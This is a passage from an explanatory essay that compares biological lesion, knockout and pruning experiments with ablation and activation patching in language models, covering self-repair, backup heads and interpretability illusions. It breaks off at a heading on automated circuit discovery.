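Otchy and colleagues found the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area that controls the song's timing. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds babbled like birds that have lost HVC. Injections slightly above Nif had no effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. But when the researchers destroyed Nif instead, birds sang normally once they resumed singing two days later.

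To see what happened during those two days, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity dropped immediately, then recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was back to normal by the third.

The researchers modelled HVC as a chain of neurons that activate one another in order, with extra input from Nif. Suppose each neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it gets 8 from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif. Without Nif the total is only 8, so the chain stops. If the neurons gradually lower their threshold to 7, the chain runs again without any new information about the song. In simulations, such adjustments reproduced the birds' recovery, including a temporary slowing of the song. The team could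 not rule out other mechanisms.

Otchy and colleagues describe such a role as permissive. An area has a permissive role if a behaviour needs its activity but no information from it, and an instructive role if it supplies information that the rest of the circuit lacks. A radio's power cord is permissive, since unplugging it stops the music but the cord doesn't determine which station plays. The same area can have an instructive role in something else. Nif helps young finches learn a song by imitation, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task.

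Suddenly silencing Nif thus shows that HVC, as currently adjusted, depends on Nif's input, while permanently destroying Nif shows that the adult song doesn't depend on information found only there. The size of the disturbance also matters. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that using light to stimulate the ends of Nif's fibres in HVC for a fifth of a second didn't measurably change the song in four birds. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the experiment stimulated the fibres instead of silencing Nif, but it shows that HVC can tolerate some sudden changes in this input.

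Even a brief disruption can trigger compensation. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, and previously quiet neurons there became active in their place. Language models can compensate even faster, with later layers making up for a disabled component within the same forward pass.

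### Lesions in a processor

In all these cases, biologists had to judge the method without knowing the right answer. In his 2002 essay *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined applying the method to a radio, which engineers understand. His biologists obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and record which damaged parts go with which faults. He also observed that a radio can fail because some of its parts are badly tuned, even if none are damaged, and the biologists' catalogue would not help with such a failure.

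Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated machine could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

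Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, and by the usual logic of lesion studies, one might call those needed only for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding binary digits, which any program can use. If *Donkey Kong* were the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up, a transistor used only for subtraction would look specific to *Donkey Kong* until someone tested a fourth game that also subtracts. Calling *FET3* a galactose gene is the same mistake. Many of the 1,565 transistors with no effect in these three tests are probably needed for other tasks, just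 as yeast genes that seem dispensable in rich medium may be needed in other conditions.

Other standard methods did little better. A program that analysed the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples shown directly helped set it. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Jonas and Kording recovered the chip's clock signal from its overall activity, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

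One objection is that starting a game is a poor choice of behaviour because it uses so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that lesions might have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. One could run a program that only adds and another that only compares numbers, and look for transistors that only one of them needs. They doubt that anyone can isolate a single function this cleanly in a brain. The worm's touch reflex suggests that researchers can sometimes get close, at least in a small nervous system.

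The test also recorded very little about each failure. If a researcher noted that a damaged processor still ran but got every sum wrong, they would have reason to suspect the adder, whichever game was running.

A more basic objection is that the processor doesn't contain the games, which are stored on cartridges. The chip can run any program, so no part of it could be specific to *Donkey Kong*, and a search for such a part was bound to fail. An animal's skills, by contrast, depend on its own wiring. HVC, for example, is specialised for song. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that functional specialisation in a mammal's brain far exceeds that in the processor, and they advise caution in generalising from one to the other. Even so, they see little reason to expect these methods to be more meaningful on brains. A language model is somewhere between the two. The prompt selects the task, as a cartridge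 does, but most of the knowledge needed for the task is in the weights. Specialised parts are therefore possible, but a part that matters for only one of three prompts may still have a general function.

The study's most useful contribution may be its standard for success. Lazebnik held that biologists would understand a system when they could fix it. Jonas and Kording extend this to the parts of a system. They say we understand a part if we can describe its inputs, outputs and operation well enough to build an artificial replacement. A list of necessary parts can't meet this standard, but the hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 come close.

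### Better experiments

Biologists have learned to compare a gene deletion's effects across many conditions instead of relying on a single failure. Giaever and colleagues found that deleting the gene *YGR182C* was harmful in the same concentrated media as deleting known members of the pathway for coping with such media, which suggested a related function. Deleting *GCS1* was harmful in those media and in two unrelated ones. They attributed this wider effect to the gene's role in secretion, which may affect many proteins in the cell's outer membrane.

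Combined deletions also show which genes a given gene interacts with. When Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes with similar sets of interactions, the smallest groups matched protein complexes and pathways. These merged into larger groups that matched processes such as cell division, which in turn merged into groups that matched compartments of the cell. Comparing these sets helps to identify a gene's partners, but finding out what the gene does with them takes other experiments.

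In a rescue experiment, researchers put the missing gene back. If the defect disappears, it was caused by losing the gene rather than by accidental damage elsewhere. For *YKL037W*, researchers could add an intact copy of that gene to some cells and an intact copy of its damaged neighbour to others, and see which restores growth on galactose. *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?* (Balciunas, 2018) suggests confirming a defect with a second, independently made mutation in the same gene.

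Rescue with a different gene needs more careful interpretation. Zebrafish that lack the gene *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* recounts that an artificially large amount of the related *smyd1a* prevents it. But the mutants don't increase *smyd1a* on their own. The rescue shows that the *smyd1a* protein can replace the *smyd1b* protein when there is enough of it, not that it normally does.

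Reversible methods let researchers remove a part after an animal has developed and then restore it. In *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025), researchers modified a worm protein, CFI-1, so that cells would destroy it in the presence of the plant hormone auxin. When they washed the auxin away, the protein returned. Worms need CFI-1 to maintain their response to a harsh touch near the tail. Researchers can't use an ordinary mutant to separate this continuing role from any earlier role in building the circuit.

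The finch experiments showed, however, that a reversible effect isn't enough to locate a function. A stronger design is to silence a part briefly, remove it permanently, prevent practice, and record from downstream areas in both cases. If the behaviour fails at first but returns while the part is still missing, the information needed for it must exist elsewhere.

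## Ablation and patching in trained networks

An ablation is the counterpart of a lesion in a trained network. A researcher runs the network on a prompt, overwrites one component's output, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the result with the normal run. The researcher also has to choose a replacement value. A deleted gene makes no protein, but an attention head's output is a list of numbers, and even a list of zeros is an input that affects the later layers.

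### Four replacement values

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth method, which uses the constant that least reduces performance on the task. This constant is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

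Suppose a component outputs a = 8 on half of all prompts and a = 12 on the other half, and the model's score for some word is

y = a + max(0, a − 10).

The first term is the component's direct contribution through the residual stream, and the second passes through a later neuron. The normal score is therefore 8 or 14. If importance is the average squared change in the score, the four methods give very different answers:

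| Ablation | Replacement for a | Resulting score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Resampling | 8 or 12 at random | 8 or 14 | 18 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Optimal | 10.5 | 11 | 9 |

Zero ablation makes the component look about 14 times as important as optimal ablation does, mainly because it also removes the 8 that the component adds on every prompt. It can also reverse the ranking of two components. A component that always adds 5 to the score carries no information about the prompt, but zero ablation gives it an importance of 25, while the other three methods give it zero. A component that adds 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half does carry information, but all four methods give it an importance of only 1 or 2.

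The songbird area Nif posed the same problem. Silencing it stopped the adult song, although the song depended only on Nif being active and not on any information from it. Mean ablation would keep this steady input and remove only the variation. Mean ablation resembles the untried experiment of making a cell produce the repressor GalS at a constant rate.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose mean ablation for this reason, after zero ablation gave noisy results. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They averaged each head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Replacing a head's output with this average removed information about which name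 was repeated, but kept the information that a name belongs in a certain place.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the example above, the component's normal values are 8 and 12. Zero is five times as far below their midpoint as 8 is, so zero ablation acts like a greatly exaggerated version of the signal for the first kind of prompt. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this point by treating every replacement value as a dose of the signal. They note that with the standard methods the dose depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt.

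On the task with the two names, the median component's importance under optimal ablation was 11% of its importance under zero ablation, 18% of its importance under resampling and 33% of its importance under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the higher values under the other three methods to spoofing, since all four methods remove the same information. But the best constant isn't always neutral. If most prompts in a task have the same answer, the constant may supply that answer and make an important component look dispensable. It can also be a value that the component never produces, like the 10.5 in the example.

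### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of a model into another to test whether the component carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

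Resampling ablation is patching with activations from a random prompt. This mostly removes information, whereas patching from a carefully matched prompt inserts a particular piece of it. Matching matters because a patch carries over every difference between the two prompts, including those the researcher isn't studying.

Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes unchanged. Deleting a binding site in the galactose experiment had much the same effect.

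### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. A few heads near the end of the model, called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

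When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output and found that others had taken over. They picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two tended to copy the wrong name.

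McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind then found compensation in a larger model on a different task (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also measured the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

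For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In two examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after McGrath and colleagues had ablated an earlier attention layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less after ablation. The two responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

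McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on prompts of one type. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

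Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect on a given token hardly predicted the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all the self-repair.

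### How a frozen model compensates

A zebrafish compensates for a damaged gene by making more of other proteins, and a lineage can adapt to the loss over generations. A model with fixed weights can do neither, so any compensation for an ablation happens within a single forward pass, as later layers apply their usual computation to an altered input.

Normalisation partly explains why ablating a head can lower a logit by less than the head contributed. Before a language model calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, which shrinks the divisor and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and ablating the head magnifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no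 other component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They consider the figure rough because they had to count negative percentages as zero and cap high ones at 100. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The two results are compatible because Ahmad's team altered only one or two neurons and swapped in values from a matched prompt, which need not shorten the final vector.

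A second source is components that oppose the output of earlier ones. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that do this. In the language model Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

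Redundancy is a third source. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. The backups can evidently copy names, but normally don't once an earlier head has done so. One explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer reduces the error remaining in the model's current guess. They also list evidence against it. For example, heads that copy information from the preceding token don't seem to have backups.

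Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the opposition exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53–57%. The researchers moved the neurons in steps from their normal value to the opposite one and measured the contribution of later components at each step. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would contribute the same amount for the first few steps and then suddenly more, whereas the contribution of a component that responds in proportion to the signal would change linearly.

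Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and nearly linearly. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 68, 52 worked against the signal and 16 passed it on. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a coupling already present in the intact model.

Their data are good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested, but the general conclusion goes further. They chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth, and studied one type of question. On the task with the two names, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line rule. The rule also allows for a backup that doesn't oppose the answer in normal runs. If the main signal has strength s, a head that contributes 1 − s adds nothing at full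 strength (s = 1) and adds 1 when the signal is gone. Its response is linear, but it would look dormant until someone ablated the main heads.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that during ordinary runs, layers in five of seven families of open models often partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that contribution, the next layer tended to write in the direction of the missing contribution, partly replacing it. The researchers caution that complete removal puts the model in an unusual state and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

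The next layer cancelled almost exactly what the earlier one had added along some directions, and reinforced it along others. Ablating a contribution that the next layer would have cancelled may change little, however large the contribution looks. But GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so this cancellation can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

A model can learn to withstand damage it never experiences in use. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model had trained without dropout. They speculated that training itself might occasionally break components. But if later layers routinely correct earlier ones, self-repair is a by-product of how the intact model works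 and doesn't require damage during training.

### Remedies that carry over from biology

Compensation in a frozen model takes no time, so some of the biologists' precautions have no counterpart. Researchers can't test a first generation before it adapts or wait out a recovery period. Every ablation resembles the sudden silencing of Nif, in that the rest of the system has had no chance to readjust. To imitate the permanent lesion, a researcher would have to keep the component disabled, train the model a little more and see whether the ability returns. But further training could teach the model a new solution, so how much training the recovery took, and on what text, would matter.

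Joint ablation carries over directly from biology. Because contributions to a logit add up, removing two independent components should do as much harm as the two separate removals combined. Greater harm suggests that each component compensates for the loss of the other, like a negative interaction between two yeast genes. In models where two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that small changes to both produced a larger response in later components than the sum of the separate responses.

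Redundancy can also change during training, so two heads that back each other up in one version of a model may not do so in the next. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads that help Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

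Wang and colleagues used joint ablation to test whether their circuit of 26 heads was a complete explanation. If it was, removing a set of these heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small discrepancies between the two, which made the circuit look complete. But a search that added whichever head increased the discrepancy most found sets where it reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference.

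Testing many prompts is as necessary here as testing yeast strains in many media. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which the rest of the model best compensated for the ablation of one head, and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists, so a neuron that acts as a backup on one prompt might not do so on another.

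The equivalent of a rescue experiment is to damage a run and then restore one part of it. A researcher can replace the names in the prompt, so that the model loses the original answer, and then patch in one head's output from the original run. If the answer returns, that head's output is enough to restore it, given everything else in the damaged run. As in biology, the evidence is strongest when the researcher restores exactly what was missing, rather than using a substitute as in the *smyd1a* rescue in zebrafish. A patch can also produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

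### States the model never met in training

An ablated model may enter a combination of internal states that no prompt would produce. Training never shaped its behaviour there, so a collapse may be weak evidence of what the component normally does. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, but came to suspect that many cases of self-repair were side effects of these unusual states. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the final vector most. Researchers can also hold the normalisation factor at its original value or use path patching to disturb less of the model.

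Patching has the same problem even when it appears to work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared normal internal states with those produced by three popular methods. One moves activity along the average difference between two groups of prompts, another rebuilds it from a set of learned features, and the third searches for a direction whose replacement changes the answer. All three controlled behaviour accurately but produced states measurably different from natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that distorting interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activity. It adds test cases with known misleading interventions, which researchers can use to check methods for detecting them.

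Software can warn of unnatural states, but a poorly chosen threshold can flag natural ones too. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, adjusting for the normal spread in each direction. It flags any distance above 2. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of natural values are that far out, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, so a typical natural output would score about 8 by the library's formula, and the library would flag almost all of them. Researchers could more safely set the threshold by measuring the distances of natural activations they had set aside.

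The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference in output between the prompts. This filters out patches with little effect, but a large effect could come from either the model's normal mechanism or an artificial one.

### A mechanism created by the patch

Makelov and colleagues used a three-unit network to show how a patch can succeed by an artificial route. The network copies its input x to its output. Its hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero.

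We can patch activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. This sets the sum h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value in the x = 5 run, and leaves their difference unchanged, so the two units go from (1, 0) to (3, 2). Since h₃ is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as a successful patch of h₃ would give. The information came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the patch used it to activate h₂, which is normally silent.

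They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, to make the model choose the wrong name. Patching an entire MLP layer instead raised the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Patching a single direction within that layer, which a program had selected for its effect on the answer, reduced the preference by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. In the residual stream, a direction found in the same way reversed the preference, reducing it by 141% before the same correction and 128% after.

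Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in the three-unit example are artificial, because under a different choice of axes the suspicious diagonal becomes the working direction and new axes take the other roles.

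It is also possible that the layer really contains two signals that normally cancel each other, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues thought this was implausible as a general explanation, because their argument implies that such directions exist in almost any layer between two communicating components. The 2026 findings make cancellation seem less unusual, but they concern different components opposing each other, not two directions in one layer.

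Researchers should compare the effect of a small part of a layer with that of the whole layer. If the part has a much larger effect, they should find out what normally cancels it before naming the part as the mechanism. The same caution applies to editing a model's weights to change a fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work through a normally inactive pathway, so its success doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact.

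### What complete access allows

A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model twice and get the same result, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Any other difference between a normal run and a run with an intervention comes from the intervention, so a single prompt can show precisely what the intervention does on that prompt. A biologist comparing a knockout with a normal strain has to allow for variation between individuals and for accidental damage from the procedure.

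Researchers can also ablate any component of a trained network. McGrath and colleagues ablated each of 64 attention and neuron layers on each of 1,209 prompts, using replacement values from 15 other prompts each time, for a total of about 1.2 million altered runs. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, few enough to test them all on a modest number of prompts, unlike yeast's 36 billion sets of three genes.

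The most useful advantage over biology is that researchers can prevent compensation. They can ablate a head while holding every later component at its original value, then repeat the ablation and let the later components respond. The difference between the two results is the compensation, which researchers can trace to individual heads and neurons. A geneticist who deletes a gene can't hold the activity of all the others fixed.

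McGrath and colleagues point out that their difficulties are almost the reverse of those in most other causal research. They know every cause in the network exactly, down to the individual weights, but the weights have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear which of them to group together as one part. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the microprocessor, but that did not settle the question for them either. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because they had no better unit, though they thought layers were probably too coarse.

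## Pruning a network down to the part that does the job

Removing one component at a time shows which parts a behaviour depends on, but not which parts are enough to produce it. To find those, researchers keep removing parts as long as the behaviour persists, then study what is left. Biologists have done this with simulated networks and with a living bacterium, and interpretability researchers have written programs that do it to language models.

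### Every wiring of three enzymes

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every possible wiring instead of pruning one. Ma, Trusina and colleagues did this for adaptation in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (2009). Adaptation is the ability to respond to a change in input and then return to the earlier output while the new input persists. Bacteria that swim towards food rely on it to detect changes in a chemical at both low and high concentrations.

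Ma and colleagues studied networks of three enzymes. A receives the input, C provides the output, and B can have any role. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, including itself. That makes nine possible links with three options each, or 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. In 3,645 of these, no path leads from A to C, which leaves 16,038. They simulated each remaining wiring with 10,000 sets of rate constants and raised the input by 20%. A circuit counted as adapting if its output changed by more than 20% at the peak and then settled within 2% of its starting value.

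No network with two enzymes adapted, and neither did any with only two links. Eleven networks with three links did, of which two are incoherent feed-forward loops and nine are negative feedback loops. Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009), in *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, report that 395 larger networks also adapted for at least 10 of the 10,000 parameter sets, and that every one contained a core from one of these two families.

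In one version of the feedback core, C activates B and B inhibits C. An enzyme works at a constant rate when it has more material than it can process. If this is true of both enzymes that act on B, then

dB/dt = k·C − d,

where k·C is the rate at which C activates B, and d is the constant rate at which another enzyme deactivates it. B stops changing only when C = d/k, a value that doesn't depend on the input. After any change in the input, B keeps rising or falling until C is back at d/k. Engineers call this integral control, because B adds up the past deviations of C, and they use it in cruise control for cars.

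In the feed-forward core, A activates both C and B, and B inhibits C. If the level of B is proportional to A, doubling A doubles both the activation and the inhibition of C, so the steady level of C stays the same. For a similar reason, the receptor in Alon's textbook is insensitive to how many copies of it there are. A loop can be incoherent, meaning that its two routes have opposite signs, without this cancellation. If A inhibits B, and A and B both activate C, the effects don't cancel as a ratio, and Ma and colleagues found that such loops adapt poorly.

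A short calculation shows why there are just two families. Let J_XY be the effect of a small increase in Y on the rate of change of X. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* gives the condition for perfect adaptation in terms of a matrix of these effects. Written out, it is

J_BA × J_CB = J_BB × J_CA.

The left side is the route from A to C through B, and the right side is the direct route multiplied by the effect of B on itself. The direct link has to exist, because if J_CA were zero, the left side would be zero too, and A couldn't affect C at all. J_BB must then be either zero or negative. If it is zero, B has no level of its own to return to, which is integral control. If it is negative, as it is for most molecules, the route through B must have the opposite sign to the direct route, which makes the circuit an incoherent feed-forward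 loop.

The calculation holds only for small changes near a steady state. Artyukhin and colleagues warn that it may miss other behaviour, and that the simulations covered less than 4% of the possible range of rate constants. But François and Siggia had earlier obtained only two classes as well, by evolving networks in simulation instead of enumerating them, so the finding does not rest on one method.

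Still, a network can contain a core and fail to adapt. The feed-forward core fixes three links in one of two ways and leaves the other six free, so 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 of the wirings contain it. Only 395 wirings adapted reliably, so at least 1,063 contain the core but adapt for almost none of the parameter sets, because the extra links interfere with it. Someone who finds this core inside a larger network still has to show that the network adapts.

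The cores also depend on what the nodes are made of. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* describes the same search for genes instead of enzymes, again with 16,038 wirings and 10,000 parameter sets each. Shi and Tang, in *Topologies for perfect adaptation in gene transcription*, report that different wirings work there. In particular, the feedback core needs an additional link by which B activates its own production. The probable reason is that cells dilute a protein in proportion to its amount, which pulls B back towards a level of its own and spoils the integral control. If B's production is also proportional to B, then

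dB/dt = B × (g(C) − α),

where α is the rate of dilution and g(C) describes how C affects production. B now stops changing only when g(C) = α, which again fixes C whatever the input.

In *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, Araujo and Liotta (2023) extended the analysis to networks of any size and found that every structure capable of adaptation implements a form of integral control, sometimes with several integrals working together. The solutions therefore share a mathematical property, and a given set of three arrows is one way to achieve it.

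### Reducing a network to its core

Most jobs have more solutions than adaptation does. In an embryo, cells can respond to their position by sensing the concentration of a morphogen, a signalling molecule that spreads out from a source. *Morphogen interpretation* notes that several studies found no good correlation between how tightly a gene binds the signal's proteins and how far from the source it switches on, so the interactions among the target genes must also matter. If binding strength alone set the distance, genes that bind tightly would switch on far from the source, where the signal is weak, and genes that bind loosely would switch on only nearby.

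Cotterell and Sharpe (2010), in *An Atlas of Gene Regulatory Networks Reveals Multiple Three-Gene Mechanisms for Interpreting Morphogen Gradients*, simulated three-gene networks in a row of cells and looked for those that turn a gene on in a single stripe. They mapped the working networks by linking any two that differed by one connection. Using this map, they could remove connections from a complicated network one at a time until they reached a core that would stop working if it lost any more. The cores used six different mechanisms, including an incoherent feed-forward loop and a mechanism that starts an oscillation and freezes it in a different phase in different cells. A biologist who knows only that an embryo makes a stripe therefore has at least six candidate mechanisms to tell apart.

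Proulx-Giraldeau, Rademaker and François (2017), in *Untangling the Hairball*, start instead from one complicated model. Their program pushes a rate constant, or a combination of them, towards zero or infinity. A rate of zero deletes a reaction, and an infinite rate makes it instantaneous. If the model performs its task at least as well as before, the program keeps the change and tries another. This reduced a model of how immune cells recognise foreign molecules from nearly a hundred rates to two parameters. The program extracted three different mechanisms from different models of this process.

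Their criterion is fitness, a score for how well the model performs the task. The score doesn't constrain how the model does so, and the reduced model could therefore rely on a mechanism that contributed little in the original. Tests on the intact system can often show which mechanism it uses. For adaptation, an experimenter could force the output C up while holding the input constant. B would respond in a feedback loop like the one above, but not in a simple feed-forward loop, where B receives a signal only from A.

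A search's results also depend on which networks it favours. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* describes a program that favours simple ones. The program recovered 31 of the 395 adaptive wirings, all from the two known families. These 31 are the simplest explanations of adaptation, but evolution did not select for simplicity, so a cell might use any of the other 364.

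### The smallest genome

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome*, tried to remove everything from a bacterium's genome that it did not need in a rich laboratory medium. They began with a synthetic version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has only 901 genes.

Their first design relied on what biologists knew about each gene, along with limited data on which genes the cell could lose one at a time, and it did not produce a living cell. Better data revealed many "quasi-essential" genes, which a cell needs for healthy growth but not for survival. A cell can tolerate the loss of one such gene, but the harm adds up as more are removed. Some genes also backed each other up, as in yeast. After three rounds of design and testing, the team had a cell with 473 genes that took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for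 the original.

The team could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes, or 31%. For some of these, the sequence indicated a general type, such as a protein that moves something across the membrane, but not what it moves. They knew the full genome sequence, had chosen every gene in it, and had good evidence that the cell needed nearly all of them, but pruning, like a single knockout, had not shown what these 149 genes did.

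The result also depends on the test a cell has to pass. The minimal cells grew, but had irregular shapes and sizes. Pelletier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic Requirements for Cell Division in a Genomically Minimal Cell*, found that adding seven genes together, five of them with unknown functions, restored normal division. If the first team had required normal division as well as growth, their minimal genome would have been larger.

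### Links that exist only on the map

To prune a gene network on a computer, a biologist needs a map of its links, and often has to infer that map from measurements of gene activity. In *Revealing Strengths and Weaknesses of Methods for Gene Network Inference*, Marbach, Prill and colleagues (2010) tested 29 inference methods on simulated networks. They knew the links in these networks, but the teams that ran the methods did not.

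The methods' errors depended on the pattern of regulation. When X regulated Y and Y regulated Z, many methods added a false direct link from X to Z. The plant networks that link genes by shared activity have the same weakness. When X regulated both Y and Z, many added a false link between Y and Z. When several regulators acted on one gene, most methods did badly at finding them all.

The first two errors each turn a pattern without a triangle into a feed-forward loop. A map with these errors will have too many such loops, so an edge-swapping test could identify the loop as a motif. Reducing the same map might leave in a shortcut that doesn't exist in the cell.

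The architecture and weights of a trained network determine its possible links, so these are known from the start. Path patching also separates direct from indirect effects, which the 29 methods confused. The difficulty is deciding which of the many links matter.

### Automated circuit discovery

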